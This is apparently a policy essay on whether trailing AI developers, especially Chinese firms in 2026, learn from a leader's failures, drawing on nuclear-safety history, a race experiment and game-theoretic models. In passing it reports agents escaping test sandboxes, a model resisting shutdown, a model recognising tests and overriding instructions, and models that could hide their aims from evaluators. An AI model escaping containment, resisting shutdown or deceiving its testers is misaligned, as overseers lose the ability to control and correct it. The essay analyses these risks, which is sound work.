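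The NRC's count of significant safety events at American plants fell from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC had tightened its rules in the same period and operators had gained experience, so the figures can't show how much. INPO also did not prevent every near miss. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, where an earlier incident had foreshadowed Three Mile Island, found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

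The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended this approach to other countries. Operators from East and West founded it in Moscow in May 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Members report events to one of its regional centres, which circulates them to the rest, and teams from other operators review each plant. As with INPO, outsiders don't see the results. This secrecy makes operators more willing to be frank, but the public can't tell whether a company has ignored its reviewers' findings.

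WANO had no regulator like the NRC to back it up, and its record is more doubtful. In 2003 its chairman, the Japanese utility executive Hajimu Maeda, warned members of a "terrible disease" that began when operators lost the motivation to learn from others. Tokyo Electric (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima, was a member throughout. After 2011 WANO reviewed its members more often and began checking their preparations for severe accidents.

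### Which causes does the record support?

Investigators who know how an accident ended can easily find warnings that seem obvious only in retrospect. It is fairer to ask whether anyone recorded the danger at the time, and whether the people who could have acted on it knew about it.

Secrecy at Leningrad passes this test. The commission's 1976 recommendations show that it understood the danger, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know what it had found. The failure at Ignalina was different, because the chief designer told the plants about the fault and people still did too little about it.

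The evidence of pressure to build and to produce electricity is also good. When Soviet officials compared three reactor types for Chernobyl, the RBMK ranked worst on engineering and cost, but they chose it largely because the equipment was available. The RBMK's designers wrote that an abrupt automatic shutdown would be unacceptable in most emergencies because the power grid depended so heavily on the plant. The IAEA official Boris Semenov wrote in the early 1980s that the Soviet Union had nearly tripled the rate at which it was adding nuclear capacity. Stopping and rebuilding the reactors then would have been very expensive.

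The evidence that a country treated a foreign accident as peculiar to the place where it happened is clearer for Japan than for the Soviet Union, because the Japanese review of 1987 was written at the time. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* concludes that the place of an accident and the type of reactor strongly affect what others learn from it. The reactors really were different, and the Japanese reviewers were right about the physics of the RBMK, but they were wrong to treat this as settling whether Japan was ready for a severe accident of its own.

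Criticism of TEPCO over Fukushima relies less on hindsight than it first seems, because in 2008 the company's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. TEPCO asked for more research and did not build a higher wall. The Onagawa plant survived the same earthquake and tsunami because its builders had planned for flooding, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fukushima study emphasizes unthinkable US nuclear disasters*. TEPCO had reason to doubt its engineers' calculation, which assumed an earthquake that many experts thought unlikely there. But protecting the generators from flooding would have been sensible even if the chance of such a tsunami had been small.

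It is harder to say how much dismissing foreign accidents adds to the risk of having one. The United States also dismissed them. After Chernobyl, several European countries required better vents to relieve pressure in containment buildings, but the NRC judged some of these upgrades not worth their cost because an accident was so unlikely, according to Truthout, a campaigning news site. Some of the American plants had the same type of containment as the damaged reactors at Fukushima. None of these plants has had a meltdown, so no inquiry has searched their owners' files for ignored warnings as thoroughly as the Soviet and Japanese inquiries did.

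## Does being behind make an AI developer more careful?

Some nuclear utilities failed to act on accidents abroad even though they were not racing one another. AI developers are racing, so a follower that stops to fix its system risks falling further behind. The fourth condition of the canary argument is that the follower will stop despite this risk.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company racing another for "technological supremacy".

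In every round both players chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. They also earned points in each round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
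|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and a player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a third of the maximum. Only players who won or tied could have a setback.

Taking a small risk could therefore raise a player's score considerably. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who does the same ties and earns 59 points, while one who chooses Unsafe just once wins with about 110 points and, even in the 90 per cent group, has only a 10 per cent chance of losing them.

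The main analysis covers 338 people, who chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and people who picked riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. But 69 per cent of that group were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a 60 per cent maximum, so the difference may partly reflect who took part.

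The result in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, which the researchers did after their predictions failed. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 per cent, enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into 57 per cent. If position made no difference, an effect at least this large would appear 4.8 per cent of the time, just under the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. In a version of the analysis that ignored each player's first choice, it would appear 11.3 per cent of the time.

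The effect also depends on the player's previous choice. The published coefficients imply that players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to repeat it when they were ahead than when they were behind. Across all rounds, position made little difference. One reason is that players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the more reckless players tend to be in front.

The rival's last move mattered more than position. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe too rose by about 84 per cent, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. This result held in every version of the main analysis.

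The rules also gave losing players a reason to be reckless that real companies don't have. A player too far behind to catch up could not have a setback, though a real developer can still have an accident after losing the race. Such a player would earn 1.4 more points a round by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival did. Players also could not learn from each other's setbacks, because these came only at the end. The experiment therefore tests whether being behind creates pressure to cut corners, but not whether a warning from the leader would counteract that pressure.

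Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their race was short and simple, and that a setback hurt only the player who had it. The players were also individuals, 28 years old on average, competing for a few pounds. A company has engineers who can object and a government that can punish it, but it may also have billions of dollars at stake. The experiment is weak evidence that followers are less careful than leaders, and somewhat better evidence that competitors copy each other's recklessness.

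### Promises that depend on rank

Some American developers take competition into account in their safety policies. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

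The policy reverses the canary argument, because it treats being behind as a reason to keep going. The reasoning is that if a company without a lead stops, its rivals will soon build the same thing, so stopping would barely make the world safer. But the company's own system can also fail, and a pause would prevent that whatever the rivals did.

The change also matters because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were so close together in 2026 that a promise to pause only with a significant lead would probably have bound none of them.

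OpenAI's version depended on what rivals did rather than on who was ahead. When it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. Even with those conditions, OpenAI could relax its requirements in response to a rival's recklessness, much as players did in the experiment.

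OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. A follower that kept this promise would give up the race for the sake of safety. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and in 2026 it was still competing with all its rivals.

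### What the 3.6 per cent counts

The usual figure for safety reporting by Chinese developers comes from SemiAnalysis, an American research firm. It examined 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. According to The Indian Express, 813 had no safety disclosure at all, and only nine, or 1.1 per cent, had results by the day of release. Thorbecke writes that a published safety report accompanied 3.6 per cent of releases, but on these figures that share includes models whose results came out later.

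According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the 857 releases consist of 741 models meant for products and 116 meant for research. To count, a company had to publish a figure or a substantial finding about a named model, for example on harmful answers, privacy or dangerous abilities. DeepSeek's public statement that it evaluates its models for safety and tests them with simulated attacks is too general to count.

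The method can make a company look worse than it is. SemiAnalysis did not count a result for one version of a model towards its other versions or sizes, so a company that released a model in ten sizes and published results only for the largest would score 10 per cent. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking companies by their percentages, because companies name and divide their models differently.

It also warns that finding no result doesn't prove that a company ran no tests. Some testing also happens outside the companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a safety benchmark that CAICT, a state-linked research institute, has run since April 2024 with help from an industry alliance. The 3.6 per cent therefore measures how much outsiders can check. It cannot show whether followers test less than leaders, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies.

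It also found that, by mid-September, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous abilities in all three of hacking, biology and loss of control. Small research models and multiple model sizes can't explain this finding.

### The autumn of 2026

Tencent, the company behind WeChat, changed course within about ten weeks. In late August it released a preview of its Hy4 model. On the model's page, *Hy4 Preview*, the company said it would rather release early and hear what broke. It also said the preview had helped improve its own training methods by proposing approaches, running experiments and learning from the results. Tencent called this "an early-stage recursive self-improvement loop" but still released the model's weights.

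Tencent released the finished Hy4 in early November. The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that Tencent had removed material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing from the training data but kept "defensive" material. Tencent said it recognised the risks of advanced hacking and biological abilities. It also published an 81-page system card that included tests by outside evaluators, which Thorbecke describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company.

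DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. According to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, DeepSeek agreed not to change or block the results. Concordia found that V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its creators, though it sometimes resisted being switched off. The August version was substantially safer than the one from April.

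The assessment came too late to affect the release it covered. The August version's weights went online on 13 August (NVIDIA, 2026), under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Concordia's results appeared in November.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, two months after Kimi K3 got out of a test sandbox and reached GitHub. It is less clear how well this worked, because removing hacking data had little effect on one of its models.

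Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3's weights in stages after a two-week delay for safety tests. It had reason to test more, because CAISI had found in July that its previous model, GLM-5.2, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, although it seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

Alibaba added safeguards to its newest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed. A closed model is easier to control but also easier to charge for, so the decision to keep it closed is alone weak evidence of Alibaba's motives.

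### What Beijing asks for

China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack. According to Arab48, the national cybersecurity standards committee prepared it under the supervision of the internet regulator. It warns that models may obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive the people testing them and hide what they can do. It also discusses how poor monitoring or isolation could let an agent act beyond its intended limits.

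Many of these warnings would fit the American incidents. But according to SemiAnalysis, the framework sets no mandatory duties based on what a model can do, and China's binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users. A Chinese safety standard for generative AI, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, reflects the older priority, as it is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

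Officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. If that includes training and release, the law could apply to a developer before it publishes a model's weights. The law is still only planned, so it did not require any company to change its practice in October or November.

The November article in *Qiushi*, which warned about human survival, is even less like an instruction. It appeared after Moonshot had limited Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it can't have prompted that decision. It probably matters because a Chinese engineer who raises the same fear can now cite a Party journal instead of an American chief executive.

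ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published before GLM-5.3 came out, suggested three ways China might release a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. The developer might release it with little interference. The government might limit access first to ministries, then to trusted companies, and only later give the public a restricted version. Or the model might stay inside laboratories and ministries, with outsiders hearing only rumours. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos in Anthropic's tests of exploiting software flaws, and Z.AI still released the weights after a short delay, which is much closer to the first scenario than to the third.

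### Why did the companies change?

The American incidents are one possible cause, along with domestic regulation, foreign customers and the growing abilities of Chinese models. Each would leave somewhat different evidence.

| Possible main cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| American incidents | Developers act soon after each disclosure and fix what failed, even if their own models are too weak to fail that way yet |
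| Domestic regulation | Companies act together, follow the official list of risks, and do less for products the rules don't cover |
| Foreign customers | Companies that sell abroad test and publish more than companies that sell only in China |
| More capable Chinese models | Each company acts when its own model reaches a certain ability, whatever has happened in America |

The timing points to the American incidents as the cause. Most of the changes came between September and November, after a summer of disclosures, and The Standard's report on Hy4 links its release to concern about AI-driven attacks. But Chinese concern about catastrophic risk predates these incidents. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China had already begun to discuss such risks more concretely. In February 2025 Chinese experts launched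 a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, though its main job was to represent China abroad and it wasn't set up to test models.

The remedies also match the American incidents only loosely. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, so the most direct lesson is to build better sandboxes and monitor them more closely. Tencent and Moonshot instead reduced their models' hacking abilities. That makes escape harder, but it helps at least as much to prevent criminals from misusing the models. The companies may also have improved their sandboxes, which outsiders wouldn't see. Internal records would be much better evidence than the release dates if they showed when each company changed its test procedures and which incident its engineers cited.

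Regulation explains some of the changes better than others. The companies knew in September what Beijing was worried about, and they may have acted early to show that they didn't need stricter rules. It is harder to explain this way why Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed, because a few months earlier, in July 2026, Xi Jinping had given a speech that the speakers in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* took as strong support for open models.

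DeepSeek has reason to win foreign customers' trust, since its models are widely used but many governments distrust them. Ynet's *גם בסין מתחילים לדאוג* notes that the United States, Australia and the Czech Republic have banned or restricted DeepSeek on government systems, and predicts that the shutdown results will make foreign sales harder. DeepSeek took that risk when it gave up control over the findings, but a favourable report would also have reassured buyers more because DeepSeek couldn't overrule the evaluator.

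But most developers abroad don't seem to have waited for such a report. In the week after its release in October, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform through which developers reach many companies' models, according to The Straits Times. Fangcun, the Beijing safety company, was still testing the model, and customers who cared mainly about safety could have waited for its results. A comparison with Chinese developers that have no foreign business would show more, but nobody seems to have made one.

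The explanation that Chinese models were becoming more capable fits Moonshot and Z.AI well, because both had models that could do serious damage by the autumn. It fits Tencent less well, because Tencent released its August preview almost casually even though the model could already help with its own training. The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3* reports that, by Tencent's own account, even the finished Hy4 trailed the best closed models at long programming tasks and at improving itself. DeepSeek was even further behind in the spring, when CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

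Chinese companies may also have copied one another. Z.AI had worked with Concordia on the risks of open-weight models in September, before DeepSeek's assessment appeared, and Moonshot limited its model's hacking abilities a month before Tencent did. In the race experiment, players were more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so. If something similar happened here, one company's caution may have made it easier for the others to be cautious.

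The most plausible explanation is that the American incidents showed what capable agents could do at a time when Chinese developers had agents capable enough for this to matter to them. The same incidents would probably have had less effect a year earlier. If this is right, followers take a warning seriously only when they are already close to the danger, which leaves them little time to act on it.

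### Are followers learning?

The case that developers who are behind are learning rests on how quickly they changed their habits. Within about four months of the Hugging Face attack, five leading Chinese developers had tested more, published more or held something back. None of them was publicly known to have had a comparable accident first. Some of their models have also improved. Concordia found DeepSeek's August model safer than its April one, and Fangcun, which took no money from DeepSeek, found V4.1 Flash safer than earlier V4 models in tests involving blackmail and dangerous tools.

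The improvements may be smaller than they look. Fangcun says V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise it was being tested, so it may behave worse in ordinary use. The model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, even though testers had told it not to interfere. The Concordia researchers warn that people with enough technical skill can get round the safety improvements in an open-weight model.

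One piece of evidence that developers who are behind don't learn from the leader is how long some took to publish system cards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, with contributions from outside testers. Any developer could have copied the idea immediately, without advanced chips. Tencent published its card 44 months later, although Chinese models trailed American ones by less than a year on most estimates. The Chinese companies' earlier models may have been too weak to need a report on whether they could escape human control, but they still needed one on whether they would explain how to make explosives, since chatbots were doing that long before 2026.

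The companies have also given up fairly little to make these changes. Tencent left out hacking material that few of its office customers will miss, and DeepSeek commissioned its assessment for a model it had already released. If a developer held back a model it could have sold and said an American accident was the reason, that would be strong evidence that followers act on the leader's failures. Z.AI's two-week delay is among the clearest sacrifices so far.

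## What if the leader's failure harms the follower too?

A follower can hear of every accident, understand it and repair its own system, and still be harmed by the next one because the damage comes from the leader's system. The last condition of the canary argument is that the first serious failure spares the follower. This may not hold, either because the harm spreads beyond the leader or because the first failure is very large and no smaller one comes before it.

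### Harm that crosses borders

Being behind delays only the dangers from a follower's own systems. A Chinese company seven months behind an American leader has seven months before its agents can do what the leader's agents do, but if one of the leader's agents escaped from a test, it could reach the Chinese company's servers the same day.

The AI incidents of 2026 mostly hit organisations that had no part in the tests. One of these organisations, Hugging Face, distributes Chinese models as well as American ones, so a more destructive attack on it could have disrupted the Chinese developers who, according to the canary argument, would learn from the failure. Nobody has reported that any of the incidents harmed a Chinese developer. The incidents are good evidence that harm can reach outsiders, but weak evidence of how severe that harm could be.

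Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned on 13 September 2026 that American models threaten China's critical infrastructure. He was writing in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, quotes him as writing that "some countries and organizations" can rapidly find large numbers of software flaws, connect them into routes of attack and carry out complex hacking. Chen named two models, Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, but didn't claim that anyone had used either against China.

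Hacking was second of the six risks on Chen's list, after hostile forces using AI to spread political rumours. The third was leaks of secrets, which he blamed partly on Chinese users who put sensitive material into foreign AI products, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. 李 reports in the World Journal that Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concludes that Beijing sees AI safety more as a contest with adversaries than as a shared problem.

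Chen was writing about deliberate attacks, so his article isn't evidence that he fears an accident in an American laboratory. But a Chinese power grid has the same weakness whether a foreign government orders the attack or an agent escapes from a test. The difference matters more for prevention, because a candid report on a broken sandbox helps engineers prevent the next escape but doesn't stop a deliberate attack.

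The damage so far is smaller than these warnings might suggest. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said in June that advanced AI could reshape hacking within months. Martin writes that reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, but attacks have not risen in proportion. He also describes a case in which hackers apparently from the follower's country used the leader's model. Anthropic said that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to find unknown flaws in a major security product.

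### Will a small failure come first?

A warning shot is a failure small enough to survive and clear enough to change what people do. Followers need the leader to have a warning shot before a catastrophe.

One reason to expect a warning shot is that current AI is uneven. A model can write excellent code and then bungle a simple plan, so a system inclined to misbehave will probably try before it is good at it, and somebody will notice. Even an attempt far less ambitious than seizing power, such as an agent tricking a company out of its money, would alarm a lot of people. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls that early writers on AI safety often assumed there would be no such warning. The post considers that assumption weaker now, partly because AI's abilities have turned out to be uneven and progress may be slower than those writers expected.

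Small failures are also likely to be more common than large ones. If small failures happen *a* times a year on average and catastrophic ones *b* times, independently of each other, the chance that a small one comes first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). With six small failures a year and one catastrophe every 20 years, this chance is more than 99 per cent.

This calculation assumes that both rates stay constant, but people who doubt there will be a warning think AI's abilities may jump. Suppose an agent that can do one hour of an expert's hacking work can cause only a survivable breach, but one that can do eight hours' work can cripple a national network. The second agent is three doublings beyond the first. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every eight months, which would put 24 months between the two agents. By February its estimate was 4.7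 months, which would put about 14 months between them. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. If one new model could complete tasks eight times as long as the last model could, there might be no time between the two agents.

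Chinese officials have considered this possibility too. Reuters reports that the safety framework China published in September 2025 described AI making a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. A follower could not count on a warning in that case.

A dangerous system might also behave well until it was too late to stop it. Some models can already tell when they are being tested. If such a model had aims that its developers would want to correct, it would have a reason to hide them. Testing would then catch only the models that hid their aims badly. *Will there be warning shots?*, an If Anyone Builds It article that accompanies a book on the danger of superintelligence, argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down. Any warning would therefore have to come from a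 much weaker system, and people might learn little from it about the stronger one.

Even a visible failure may not work as a warning. If it stops short of catastrophe, a developer can always call it a bug, patch it and move on. *the myth of ai warning shots as cavalry*, another forum post, argues that several earlier warnings failed because even the experts disagreed about what was happening. Its author took ChatGPT as a warning, but only because she had already worked out what a talking computer would mean for the future. *what convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, on LessWrong, sets a demanding standard, requiring a model to subvert security in a way that people could explain only by concluding that it was misaligned and trying to escape.

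The Hugging Face attack falls short of that standard. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out the scoring, and many safeguards were switched off, so a sceptic can blame the test rather than the model's aims. But the attack meets three of the four criteria for a warning in *warning shots for ai existential risk will society answer*. It was sudden, unexpected and timely enough for a developer seven months behind to use. The fourth criterion is that a warning should be visceral, which the attack hardly was, because nobody was hurt.

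I think the 2026 incidents settle part of this debate. They show that AI systems can fail publicly in ways people survive. They also show that small failures have come first for dangers that weak and strong systems share, such as breaking into computers to do well on a test. The incidents are much weaker evidence about a system that deliberately hides what it is doing, because such a system would not have shown up in them.

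Followers may not have to wait for the leader's accidents either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether researchers could stage controlled failures that would convince people. A demonstration on a follower's own model would be harder to dismiss as somebody else's problem.

### Races with a shared disaster

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out what happens to the value of waiting when a disaster strikes everyone. Two states race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader, and its deployment ends the race. AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. With probability π it does what its developer intends, in which case the follower gets a share S of the value and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D:

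leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, the chance of success is one half, and the follower gets no share of the value. The last column shows what waiting would be worth if the catastrophe hit only the leader.

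| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Go first | Wait, and share the loss | Wait, and escape the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −960 | −1,000 | 0 |

The canary argument depends on the last column, where waiting is better than going first by a margin that grows with the size of the catastrophe. Tan compares this to a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first survives. When both states bear the loss, going first is better by 40 in either row, even though it has a negative expected value.

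In the first row, a state will go first if AGI is worth more than 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 220. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region". If D is 2,000, the upper limit rises to 2,020 and the lower one stays at 20.

The result depends on each state believing that the other will deploy if it doesn't. If neither deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −60 or −100. In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan acknowledges this result but replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

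Tan also predicts that a warning shot won't slow the race by itself, because it only raises people's estimate of D. That seems too narrow to me, because news of an accident should also lower their estimate of π, which does affect the decision. If π fell from 50 to 10 per cent in the example, AGI would have to be worth more than 100, instead of 20, for going first to be better.

The two states may also differ in how safe they are. Tan shows that a state that believes it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to hurry, worth D times the difference between the two probabilities of success. By the same formula, if the follower's AGI had a 40 per cent chance of success and the leader's had a 50 per cent chance, the follower would do better to let the leader go first once D exceeded 300. A follower can therefore have a good reason to wait even when the disaster is shared, because the leader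 is more careful.

In Tan's model, a state can't lower the risk by slowing down a little. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, allows for this in a race between three American companies. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and its payoff is:

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first term is the chance that none of the companies causes a catastrophe, where H is the total risk from their research. The second discounts later rewards, where T is the number of months the company takes to finish and r is the monthly discount rate. The third is the reward, where Π is the prize for commercial leadership, p is the company's chance of winning it, and B is what each company keeps if there is no catastrophe.

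When one of three companies slows down, it makes everyone safer but counts only a third of the benefit, the part that protects its own reward. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. With N companies, each accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces H by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)w, where w is the prize's share of the total reward and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning. In Gan's main example, this threshold is about 0.083. If one rule bound all three companies, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough.

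Racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. If only one company adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow down just a little, and the chance of catastrophe is 57 per cent.

In Gan's figures, caution also cuts that company's chance of winning the prize from a third to about 1 per cent. It raises everyone's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to 43 per cent, but the cautious company's payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's roughly doubles.

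These numbers are illustrative. They are based on the same forecasters' example as Gan's two-country model, and he chose κ so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, so it applies to China and the United States only by analogy.

Fear of disaster restrains the companies in this model, unlike the states in Tan's, because each company can reduce the danger by slowing down. Gan also cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can race forever if the shared risk is low but not if it is high. The risk of a shared disaster therefore still gives a follower reasons to be careful about its own systems, but the follower can no longer protect itself by letting another company go first.

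### What if the leader succeeds?

Some people in a trailing country worry more about the leader's success than about its failure. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, describes two ways a superintelligence might provide one: crippling an enemy's military command by hacking, or improving itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. If either is possible, a follower that waits to see whether the leader's AI is safe may find out only after it has lost any say in what happens next.

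Mythos made this worry concrete in China. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, thinks China cannot leave such a "cyber nuclear weapon" in American hands alone. In June he warned of "one-way transparency", which suggests that one side can see the other's weaknesses while its own stay hidden. *周鸿祎：网络安全面临第二次“单向透明”，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos* (2026), a report on his speech, adds that he wants China to protect its infrastructure, just as the Americans were using Mythos to protect theirs. Zhou was launching a rival product at the time, so he had a commercial interest in making this case. He conceded that even a Chinese Mythos would not remove every risk, because nobody can find every flaw.

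Wang himself doubts that the advantage would last. He thinks China is behind, but not by years, so its developers would probably follow closely if an American company built superintelligence. In his view, unless the advantage was immediately decisive, the United States could not keep its monopoly, just as it could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. He also thinks the race has no finish line, since a country still has to spread AI through its economy.

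Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy Institute article, replies that being first with the atomic bomb mattered a great deal in the Second World War, but that it is less clear whether coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. How much a follower loses by waiting therefore depends on whether AI becomes as important a weapon as the bomb, and on how close the two countries are to an all-out struggle.

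This disagreement matters in Tan's model because the pressure to go first comes from the assumption that the follower gets almost nothing. If the follower could expect 40 per cent of the value in the example above, leading and following would be worth the same. The contest in Gan's model is milder, with a six-month head start giving a company odds of only about 1.6 to 1 against an otherwise equal rival. Those odds are for commercial leadership, though, and a military advantage might be much harder to reverse.

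Fear of the leader's success can also make the follower dangerous. Tan thinks reliable monitoring would reduce the pressure to rush early in a race, because a leader that knew its rival was far behind could take its time. Near the end, the follower could learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and it might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. He therefore wants to combine monitoring with an agreement that guarantees the loser part of the gains.
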